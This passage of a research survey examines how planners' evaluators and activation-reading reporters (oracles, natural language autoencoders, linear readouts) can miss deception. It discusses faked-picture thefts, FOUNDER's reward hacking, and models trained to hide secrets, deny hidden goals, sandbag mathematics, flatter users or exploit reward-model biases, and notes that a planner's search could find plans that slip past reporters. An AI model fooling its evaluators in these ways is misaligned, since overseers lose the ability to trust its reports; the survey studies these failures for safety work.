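| Change to z2 | Score for an ordinary safe diamond | Score for a visible theft | Score for a theft with a faked picture |
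|---|---|---|---|
| none (s = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| shrinks to a fifth (s = 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| disappears (s = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| reverses sign (s = −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If z2 disappears, the model can no longer distinguish the diamond from the picture, so its predictions get worse, but only in the rare cases where the two differ. The ordinary scores never change, because z2 is zero whenever the picture is accurate. If the sign of z2 reverses, an evaluator that correctly scored the diamond now scores the picture, even though its weights are the same. A sudden reversal seems unlikely in gradual training. Shrinkage is more plausible, since an encoder with limited capacity gains little predictive accuracy from keeping a strong signal for something that rarely matters to its predictions.

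Joint training corrects this only if the training data still include faked pictures with the right labels. Without them, the reward model can fit all its training data and still drift. Vakalis's August paper suggests that readouts can also fail without any change in the encoder. On three TD-MPC2 models, a readout of the task quantity worked for states the agent normally visits but failed for states reached by random actions. An agent that improves will visit new states, so its evaluator may become outdated even if the encoder stays the same.

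As an easy precaution, designers could store the original observations behind each human judgment, encode them again whenever the encoder changes, and refit the evaluator. They could also keep a fixed set of unusual cases, such as known thefts with faked pictures, and check their scores after each update. Both methods work only if someone has found and labelled the relevant cases. An evaluator with its own pretrained representation would not depend on the planner's changing latent code, but the world model's predictions would have to be in a form that the evaluator can take as input.

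## Experiments with evaluators trained apart from the world model

An evaluator with its own representation is usually a vision-language model. These models learn from huge collections of captioned images and videos, so they can score tasks described in words without reward data from the robot. But their training normally includes none of the planner's latent states. Researchers have tried translating between the two models' representations, giving the evaluator decoded video, and making the world model predict in words.

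### Translating a task into latent states

Several later systems build on or compare themselves with GenRL, an agent for simulated robots. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, trained a Dreamer-like world model on images and actions, with no rewards and no text. Their evaluator was InternVideo2, which turns either an eight-frame clip or a sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. A clip and a sentence that match should get similar embeddings. GenRL gets from a sentence to a trained policy in four steps:

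1. A *connector* learns to turn embeddings into latent states. Each clip from the robot's recordings goes through both InternVideo2 and the world model's encoder, which gives an embedding and a matching sequence of latent states. The connector learns to predict the states from the embedding.
2. An *aligner* corrects for the fact that sentences and clips occupy different regions of the embedding space. The robot data had no captions from which to learn this correction. Mazzaglia and colleagues instead added random noise to the clips' embeddings and trained the aligner to recover the originals. At test time, it treats a sentence's embedding as a noisy clip.
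3. The connector turns the aligned sentence into a sequence of target states. Each state in an imagined rollout then earns the reward r = cos(g(s_imagined), g(s_target)), where g is the first linear layer of the world model's decoder. The reward is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. GenRL also looks for the point in the rollout that best matches the start of the target, so that a robot lying on the floor has time to get up before it runs.
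4. A policy and critic train on these rewards inside the world model.

GenRL needed the aligner to perform well. Across five simulated environments, it averaged 0.76 with the aligner and 0.17 without it, on a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is an expert's.

Mazzaglia and colleagues also built the reverse system, which translates the planner's latent states into the evaluator's space. A small network predicts InternVideo2's embedding from each latent state, and the reward is the cosine between that prediction and the sentence's embedding. Both systems used the same world model and vision-language model. On 14 tasks, the system that maps the task into the planner's latent space scored 0.80, and the reverse system scored 0.70.

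This comparison does not isolate the effect of direction, because GenRL matches a sequence of states over time while the reverse system compares one embedding at a time. GenRL's advantage also varied by task. On making a stick figure stand, GenRL scored 0.70 and the reverse system 0.32, but on turning on a kitchen burner, GenRL scored 0.62 and the reverse system 0.78.

A later comparison suggests that direction matters less than the form of the reward. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FOUNDER*, map the task to a single goal state, and their world-model state includes a memory of earlier observations that GenRL's target states leave out. The reward is minus the predicted number of steps from the imagined state to the goal. The step predictor learns from pairs of states in the same recording, where the gap is known, and treats states from different recordings as maximally far apart. The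 FOUNDER experiments covered 19 tasks:

| Method | Reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GenRL | cosine with target states | 0.60 |
| Reverse system | cosine with the sentence's embedding | 0.57 |
| GenRL, modified | predicted steps to the target | 0.59 |
| FOUNDER, modified | cosine with the goal state | 0.52 |
| FOUNDER | predicted steps to the goal state | 0.81 |

The gap between the two directions shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. Neither of FOUNDER's changes helped alone, but together they added about 0.2. With the cosine reward, FOUNDER did very well at making a two-legged walker stand (1.02) and very badly at making it walk (0.19). Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to reward hacking. The walker can presumably match one frame of walking by holding the pose, but this earns little if the reward measures progress through time.

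In FOUNDER, the vision-language model only chooses the goal. A network trained on the planner's own latent states does the scoring, so FOUNDER combines an outside evaluator with an inside one.

### What the direction changes in the vault

The vault example gives a reason to prefer mapping the task into the planner's space, although none of these experiments tested it. Suppose the camera picture is accurate in every training clip. Clips that show a diamond then always come with the latent state z = (√2, 0), so the connector learns this as the target for "the diamond is in the vault". A theft with a faked picture has z = (1/√2, −1/√2), at distance 1 from the target, and a visible theft has z = (0, 0), at distance √2. If the score is minus the distance, the faked picture scores worse than a safe diamond, even though nobody labelled any fakes.

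The reverse system learns to predict the embedding of the picture. If its training clips include faked pictures, it will learn to score them exactly like real diamonds. If they don't, training doesn't determine how it scores a fake, as with the linear evaluator.

This difference can change which plan the planner chooses. Guarding the diamond succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the vault visibly empty, so its expected score under the distance rule is −√2(1 − p). Faking the picture scores −1. The planner therefore guards the diamond whenever p is above about 0.29. With a reverse system that had learned from fakes, it would fake the picture whenever p is below 1.

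This protection requires a latent state that records whether the diamond is there and a distance measure that depends on that information. GenRL fails the first requirement because each of its target states contains only the information in a single image. FOUNDER's state could meet it if earlier observations had revealed the theft.

With a full target, a state also scores worse if it lacks something that normally accompanies the goal. A safe diamond behind a broken camera is also at distance 1, so it scores no better than the theft. Mazzaglia and colleagues saw a milder version of this in GenRL, whose targets were often slightly in motion even when the task was to reach a static state. They give this as the reason other methods sometimes beat GenRL in the kitchen environment.

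Translation also can't supply distinctions that the evaluator doesn't make. InternVideo2 had trouble telling forward flips from backward ones, so Mazzaglia and colleagues counted both as success. They also had to tune the wording of the tasks. The prompt for making a four-legged robot run was "spider running fast", because the vision-language models were biased towards human actions. GenRL's decoder can turn the target states into images, so a person can check how GenRL has interpreted a prompt before training begins. In Minecraft, however, these images were too blurred to show much detail.

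*Grounded World Model* (2026) avoids translation by training the world model to predict directly in the evaluator's representation. Given the current frame and a sequence of actions, the world model predicts a frozen video-language model's internal code for the future clip. The frozen model's readout then compares the predicted code with the task description. The planner and evaluator share a code from the start, and the world model needs no language labels. However, the planner can only predict what the video-language model's code can express. If that code doesn't distinguish forward flips from backward ones, neither the planner nor the evaluator will.

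### Judging predicted video

An evaluator that judges decoded video needs no translator, and people can watch the same video. However, the video may be wrong even when it looks convincing.

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) used world models to generate a video for each candidate action in tasks such as pushing a block with a robot arm. The planner preferred actions whose videos ended closest to the goal. The paper scores each decision by its regret, which is how much worse the chosen action actually was than the best one available. A regret of 0 means the planner chose the best available action, and 1 is the average for a random action.

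In a simulated tabletop task, the quality of a model's videos was almost unrelated to the regret of its decisions (a correlation of about −0.03). The 22% of decisions with the best videos, by a standard measure of pixel accuracy, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The ordinary world model made more realistic videos than the models Kim and colleagues had corrected, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

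Their alternative is a certificate calculated from the training data. For a planner π and an alternative action b, it is

Cert_b = û_π − û_b − ε‖α_b − α_π‖.

The first two terms are the world model's predicted scores for the planner's choice and for b. The number ε is the typical error in the differences between predicted scores. Each weight α compares how often a policy takes an action with how often that action appears in the training data, so rarely recorded actions get large weights. A positive certificate means that the planner's choice still looks better than b after allowing for error and sparse data.

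Suppose the model predicts that the chosen action will beat b by 0.3, with ε = 0.05, and b appears in half the comparable training clips. If the chosen action appears in a quarter of them, the last term is 0.05 × √(1/0.25 + 1/0.5), or about 0.12, and the certificate is 0.18. If the chosen action appears in only 0.5% of the clips, the last term rises to 0.71 and the certificate falls to −0.41, even though the video may look just as good.

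Certified decisions made up 22% of the total, and their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. When the certificate fails, it also helps show what to do. With very little data, considering more candidate actions didn't reduce regret, which went from 0.75 to 0.77. Collecting 300 new clips of the missing actions cut it from 0.73 to 0.29.

This is good evidence that an evaluator should account for where the world model's training data are thin. However, the certificate doesn't test the scoring rule, which scores the outcome video. If the rule gave full marks to any video that showed a diamond, and the training data contained plenty of faked pictures, a plan to fake the picture would pass, because the certificate protects only against wrong predictions and the world model would have predicted the misleading picture correctly.

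Researchers also write instructions that tell the judge which errors to look for. Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, sampled ten candidate action sequences for a simulated robot, generated a video of each, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the best. The robot's success rate rose on a range of tasks, and rose further with more candidates. But their video model was too optimistic, and robots succeeded more often in its videos than in the simulator. Gemini's instructions therefore warned it about three common flaws:

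- *Ghost contact*: an object moves although the gripper is only near it.
- *Coasting*: an object keeps moving towards its goal after the gripper has let go.
- *Frame jumps*: the goal state appears suddenly after a break in the video.

The judge also had to output the cause of the outcome before its verdict on whether the task had succeeded. Alzayer and colleagues chose this order to prevent explanations made up to fit the final frame.

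These rules are sensible, but they cover only errors that people have already noticed. A picture of a diamond held in front of the vault camera would break none of them. The coasting rule also doesn't account for momentum, so it would reject a ball that the robot had correctly rolled into place.

A video's final frame is a poor guide to whether the video followed the rules. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators on puzzles such as rotating pipe segments until they all connect. At best, 35.2% of a generator's videos for one puzzle ended in a solved state. But none of the 1,890 videos passed every check that each frame was legal and each change followed the rules. In some, pipes changed type or moved to other cells.

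Giving such videos to a planner can make it perform worse. One language model solved 29.5% of the pipe puzzles alone, but only 5.7% to 9.5% when it could use video generators to preview its plans. But on a rope-untangling puzzle, the previews raised its success rate from 19.0% to between 24.8% and 27.6%.

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing among the same eight candidate plans in navigation, robotics, gaming and driving. A plan succeeded if it ended within one average step of where the recorded human or robot ended, and robot arms also had to finish with the gripper in the right state.

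| How the plan was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.13 |
| General vision-language model, watching imagined video | 0.26 |
| Trained ranker, using the imagined future | 0.28 |
| Trained ranker, using only the instruction and the actions | 0.30 |
| Both trained rankers combined | 0.39 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 |

The general judge doubled the success rate of random choice without any training on the task. But a ranker that saw no images did slightly better, which suggests that much of the useful information was in the actions. The imagined future was most useful when added to the actions. When Wu and colleagues gave that ranker a view of the starting scene instead of an imagined future, success rose only to 0.31. They compared the plans with recorded routes instead of executing them, so the results don't show how often a judge would approve a plan that looked right but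 failed.

### Predicting states in words

A world model can also describe the future in language, which people and language models can both read. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Vision Language World Model, in which a plan is a series of actions, each followed by a description of how the world has changed. After "preheat the skillet", for example, the description might be that the skillet has gone from cold to hot and is ready for cooking. A separate language model, the critic, reads the goal and the predicted series and gives the whole plan a cost, rather than forecasting rewards. The planner picks the plan with the lowest cost.

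Chen and colleagues trained the critic without human ratings. They took part of a real plan and made three altered versions: one with the correct next steps added, one with steps from an unrelated task added, and one with the steps in the wrong order. The critic learns to give the correct continuation a lower cost than the original, and the other two a higher cost. For each pair in which C₊ should be lower than C₋, the main part of the loss is

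max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)²,

which is zero once the gap is at least 1.

Five annotators compared plans from different systems in 550 pairs. Plans that the critic had chosen from 20 candidates earned a rating of 1261 on Elo, the rating system used in chess, compared with 992 for the baseline. With a gap of 269 points, the higher-rated system should win about 82% of direct comparisons. But the gain may be smaller than it looks. The results table labels the baseline as the model's plans without a search, while the text describes it as a search for the plan with the *highest* cost. If the text is correct, the experiment compared the plans the critic rated best with those it rated worst.

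The state descriptions help the critic. In one test, it had to find the point where a plan reached its goal before continuing with irrelevant steps. It was 96.9% accurate with the descriptions and 88.1% accurate with the actions alone. On videos filmed in people's kitchens, which were unlike the critic's training data, removing the descriptions cut accuracy from 90.1% to 64.0%. The task itself closely resembles the critic's training, though. On plans from other sources, which listed only actions, the critic was 50.0% accurate, about the same as a general text-ranking model (49.3%).

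Describing states in words makes the evaluator's input readable but loses most information about exact positions, forces and timings. That loss is acceptable for a recipe but much less so for a robot's grip. To produce the training descriptions, one model captioned the videos and another turned the captions into plans and states. Captioning reduced one video collection from 1.1 terabytes to less than 900 megabytes of text.

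More seriously, the captions leave out facts that the camera doesn't show, and the language model fills in what the actions should have achieved. It may well write that the skillet is hot when the stove was never on. In the ELK report's terms, the language model is closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator, because it describes what a sensible viewer would conclude. The critic's bad examples don't correct this, since they contain irrelevant or misplaced steps but no steps that appear to work and actually fail.

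*Semantic World Models* (2025) uses language more selectively. Its model takes an image, a proposed sequence of actions and a question about the future, and answers the question without generating any video. An evaluator can query just the fact it needs, but it relies on the model's answers, which have the same weakness if the training answers come from what the camera shows.

### Whether separately trained networks share a representation

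Translation would be much easier if networks with different training ended up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening, because all such networks are modelling the same reality. They checked whether pictures that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this counts as strong.

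In 2025, Jha, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translating text embeddings from one model's space to another's without any matched pairs, using only the overall shape of the two sets of points. In the best cases, the translated embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct one. But all of these models embed text, and a robot's latent states and a vision-language model's embeddings have much less in common.

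The GenRL results are less encouraging. GenRL's score fell to 0.17 when sentences went directly into a connector trained on video, even though the text and video embeddings come from the same model, which was trained to match them. The choice of evaluator also mattered. In the kitchen tasks, the reverse system scored about 0.71 with InternVideo2 and 0.17 with LIV, another pretrained vision-language model, without fine-tuning. This gap suggests that the two models' representations are not interchangeable for this purpose.

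A translation can have a high average similarity to the correct embeddings and still lose the one distinction an evaluator needs. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and one direction records whether the diamond is real, with a component of 0.2 for a real diamond and −0.2 for a fake. This component accounts for only 4% of the squared length. A translation that reverses its sign and gets everything else right always has a cosine similarity of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 with the correct embedding, but an evaluator that relies on this direction would get every diamond wrong. A translation that deletes the component would have a higher similarity, 0.98, and the evaluator could no longer distinguish real diamonds from fakes.

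Comparing neighbours doesn't reveal the reversal either. Reversing one component is a reflection, which preserves all distances between points, so each point keeps the same neighbours and the agreement is perfect. A method that uses only the shape of the two sets of points could detect the reversal if real diamonds were much more common than fakes, because the set would then be lopsided. If the set were symmetrical in that direction, no such method could determine the sign. A single matched pair would be enough to determine it if someone knew whether its diamond was real.

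## Experiments on reading what a language model represents internally

To test a reporter, researchers need a system that represents one thing and outputs another, and they need to know which is true. These conditions are rare in robot experiments but easy to create with language models. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, train a reporter on the model's internal state, and check the reporter's output against the facts. The internal state consists of activations, the vectors that the network computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). These activations correspond to the planner's latent state.

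### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

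They then trained linear readouts on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the simple, trusted training cases in the ELK report. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a readout gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). On the hard questions, a readout trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best readout trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap:

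(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.75.

Recovery was 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. A readout trained on correct answers in Bob's contexts scored 0.86, so the truth was almost fully available there. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from what the readout learned rather than from missing information.

The correct answer and the model's output match in Alice's contexts but differ in Bob's. A readout trained on Alice's contexts can therefore fit the data by tracking either one. A readout that tracks the correct answer is a direct translator for one question. One that tracks the output resembles a human simulator if the model learned its errors by imitating people.

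Readouts on the middle layers mostly continued to give correct answers in Bob's contexts, while readouts on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's errors. High accuracy on Alice's questions was a poor predictor of which would happen. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that performs nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This rule of thumb needs no labels from Bob's contexts, but they proposed it partly because they had seen which layers transferred well.

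Two methods that find a truth-like direction without labels rarely copied the output. But they were less accurate overall, and one recovered nothing on the model tested with more varied question wording.

These results are encouraging, but the task is easier in several ways than judging states in a planner's world model. Language models learn from human text, so "true" and "false" are probably close to concepts they use, whereas a planner may have no simple counterpart to "the diamond is in the vault". Training on Alice's questions also encouraged each model to keep computing the correct answer. Most importantly, the test can't distinguish the truth from what a well-informed person would say, because the two are the same for sums and capital cities. A human simulator that imitated a careful person with a calculator and an atlas would therefore pass.

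Mallen and colleagues also tried a version of anomaly detection, the approach the Alignment Research Center turned to in 2022. They recorded the typical pattern of readout scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts with unusual patterns. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But they also scored 0.79 to 0.88 on questions about authors, where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so they may have been partly detecting the change of name.

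### Putting questions to activations

A linear readout answers one question, and someone has to collect labels for it. An Activation Oracle is a more general reporter, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it was meant to read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the second layer, each placeholder's own activation h is combined with an activation v from the target model:

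h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the original, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracles had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the target model had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. Oracles for open models answered questions about that person correctly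 about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

The second test is important because an oracle can succeed without reading anything hidden. It can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is close to what a human simulator does. When the prompt contains only a name, the text doesn't reveal the person's favourite food, so a correct answer is either a guess or based on knowledge stored in the model.

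Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage text inversion during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. This and other changes raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Their oracles still often invented details. Asking ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight samples agreed on raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of cases.

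The wording of a question also affects an oracle's accuracy. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle read activations from a passage in which the target model had already stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 7 of 16 when asked what the model was recommending, though the activations were the same. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that making an oracle choose from 20 candidate words could more than double its accuracy. This helps when the right answer is on the list, but it won't reveal a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

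A detector can also perform well overall but miss most of one model's lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle on eight models trained to deny their hidden goals, and the oracle separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00. But with a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 2%, the oracle caught only 18 of 282 lies (6%) from a model trained to underperform at mathematics, and between 13% and 99% of lies from each of the other seven.

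### Oracles that learn not to report something

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from the particular model it will read can make it worse at reporting exactly what an auditor wants to know, even though this is an obvious way to try to improve it. They trained versions of one language model to each hide a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"), and trained a separate oracle on each version. The oracles' training questions were the standard ones and did not ask for the secret word.

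| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game. For models trained to refuse instead, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

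The oracle still contained information about the word. A linear readout on its late layers could identify the word far more often than chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as hidden words, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

A likely explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret word because it was present in every training example but never helped with the answer. If so, retraining an evaluator on the planner's latest latent states might also teach it to ignore a flaw that is present in all of them. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words, so it isn't clear how common the effect is. An easy precaution would be to compare the retrained evaluator with one trained before the flaw appeared.

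### Turning activations into text and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's autoencoders, which do not need these because they use the activation itself to check the description. One language model, the "verbalizer", turns an activation h into a short text z, and another, the "reconstructor", turns z back into an activation, AR(z). The two models train together to minimize the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². Their score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

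The descriptions have helped researchers find the causes of unwanted behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another test, automated auditors investigated a model trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors with an autoencoder could find the cause without access to the model's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools.

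But a description can be false even when a reconstructor rebuilds the state well from it. Suppose a verbalizer writes "stolen" whenever the diamond is safe and "safe" whenever it is stolen. A reconstructor trained alongside it will learn the reversed meanings and still rebuild every state perfectly.

To keep the words close to their usual meanings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on descriptions written by Claude, and later penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. However, Claude writes these descriptions from the text alone, by imagining what a model reading it would be thinking about. The words therefore initially stand for what an intelligent reader would infer from the visible evidence, which is how a human simulator would use them.

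Like entropy, the average error gives little weight to rare deceptions. Suppose the diamond is safe in 50% of cases, visibly stolen in 49%, and stolen with a faked picture in 1%. A verbalizer that writes "the diamond is in the vault" whenever the picture shows the diamond is wrong about every faked picture. A reconstructor using these descriptions can still explain 98% of the variance in the vault's two-number latent state, well above what the real autoencoders achieve.

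*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested how the truth of an autoencoder's descriptions relates to the quality of its reconstructions. Claude was asked to write false starting descriptions for an autoencoder of a small open model. The autoencoder started from these descriptions explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one started from normal descriptions, but only 0.7% of the false-start version's claims about the text were plausible. The normal version's share of plausible claims was also low, and fell from 21% to 7.6% as its reconstructions improved.

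A few true words may account for most of the variance that the descriptions explain. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the ending explained 67% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less (61%), but its descriptions were more accurate. The text supported 64% of their claims about themes and 24% of their claims about details.

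Lek, Xia and colleagues found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that descriptions can be both informative and false. In their autoencoders for three open models, between 78% and 84% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Another language model that saw only the descriptions could still correctly answer about the same share of multiple-choice questions about the text. The share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly flat. In both studies, "false" means false about the text. The other claims can't be checked because nobody has a list of what the model was computing.

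Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to be an arrow of length 1 pointing right, left, up or down. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, so the lowest possible expected squared error is the same with or without it. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy arrow lies between right and up, "it is horizontal" now helps a lot. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72%, from 78% to 61% and from 81% to 73% on the three models, though most claims were still unsupported.

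A stronger check is to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers much more often.

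Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such results connect the internal state to the choice. They point out that the same edit would work whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. This matters less for an evaluator than for a theory of the model's mind. A description that reliably predicts the effects of interventions would be useful in any of these cases, but a success rate of about half is still far from reliable.

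### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Another approach changes what the model learns from imperfect feedback and leaves its activations alone. In August 2026, Harris, Corra and colleagues proposed *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, in which each training example includes a description of the evaluator that scored it, such as how easily it is swayed. After training, the model receives a description of a better evaluator than any it trained with. The hope is that the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator's quality and will give those an ideal evaluator would reward.

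In one experiment, a model was trained on political articles written from four slanted points of view, each with a label. When asked for an "unbiased" article, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, before any training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so training with labels prevented only part of the decline.

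The other experiment used one-digit sums. The model had to say whether a user's answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, correcting the user earned a reward of 1 and agreeing earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility". Training used s between 0.5 and 1.5, and the test used 0. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of nine runs, the model learned to use the label well, but in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before.

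The sums are a fairly easy test, because honesty was rewarded more than agreement whenever s was below 1. The model therefore saw some evaluators who rewarded the truth, and only had to continue the pattern. In the vault, some thefts could fool every training evaluator, so a model told to expect a perfect evaluator might report the truth, or it might report what the most careful evaluator in its training data would have concluded. Harris and colleagues cite the distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator as motivation, but neither experiment distinguishes them in cases that every training evaluator would get wrong.

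### From single facts to whole plans

In all these experiments, researchers can only mark a reporter's answers if they already know the right ones. They can hide a word or plant a false rule, and then pretend not to know about it. Testing a reporter on something that no person understands is much harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they used descriptions to measure whether Claude suspected that it was being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they checked that the measure fell when they made the prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only recorded how artificial a prompt looked would respond in the same way.

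Most of the tests also concern a single fact, such as a secret word or whether a sum is correct, while a plan's value depends on many facts and on how much each one matters. If a reporter is right about each of 20 independent facts 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. An evaluator also has to know which facts to ask about. An autoencoder could help because it produces descriptions without being asked a question, but someone would still have to work out which of its claims were true and what they implied for the plan.

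A reporter's errors do more harm when a planner searches for high-scoring plans. Suppose a reporter misses 5% of harmful plans, and a planner considers 50 harmful plans that would otherwise score well. If the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that the reporter misses at least one, and the planner may well choose it. The quirky models, the secret-keeping models and the models that Anthropic audited had not been optimized to evade the reporters that read them, so the reporters' error rates in those experiments are probably lower than a planner's search would produce.

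## Theories of how the brain values learned representations

Animals inherit some of their goals. A rat is born with circuits that respond when it runs low on water, food or salt. But it has to learn what its surroundings contain and what leads to what, and its genes can't specify which cells will represent a particular burrow or lever. Its inborn drives therefore have to evaluate situations that its brain represents in a code learned after birth.

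The cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, learns to represent and predict the animal's situation, so it is the brain's closest equivalent to a world model. The striatum, which lies beneath it, receives input from the cortex and, in the standard theory, stores how much reward to expect. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain adjust the connections between the two. Many of these neurons signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the received and the expected reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are mostly hard-wired, monitor the body's needs and control inborn reactions, such as gaping at a disgusting taste.

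The standard theory is temporal-difference learning. The striatum stores a value V(s) for each situation s and updates it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and α is the learning rate. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. A stored value is quick to use, but it is a single number that doesn't record what the reward was. A lever that delivered food to a hungry rat therefore keeps its high value when the rat is full, until the rat presses it again and finds the food less rewarding.

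### Storing predictions instead of values

The successor representation splits this number into two parts. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, examine it as a way for the dopamine system to support flexible choices. The learned map is a table M, in which the entry M(i, j) is the expected number of future visits to situation j starting from situation i, with later visits counting for less. The evaluator supplies a list of weights r, one for each situation. The values are then

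V = Mr, or V(i) = Σ_j M(i, j) · r(j).

Suppose a cue predicts 0.8 visits to food and 0.2 visits to water. For a hungry animal, food has a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0, so the cue is worth 0.8. If the animal becomes thirsty instead, the weights switch and the cue is worth 0.2. The animal doesn't have to relearn anything, because its predictions are still correct. The brain could learn M with the same rule as before by counting visits instead of rewards.

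The theory explains how value passes from food back to a cue, but it assumes that hunger is linked to the part of the learned map that represents food. If the predictions for food and water swapped places in the map, the cue's value under hunger would be wrongly computed as 0.2 instead of 0.8. An evaluator can make the same kind of error when its encoder changes.

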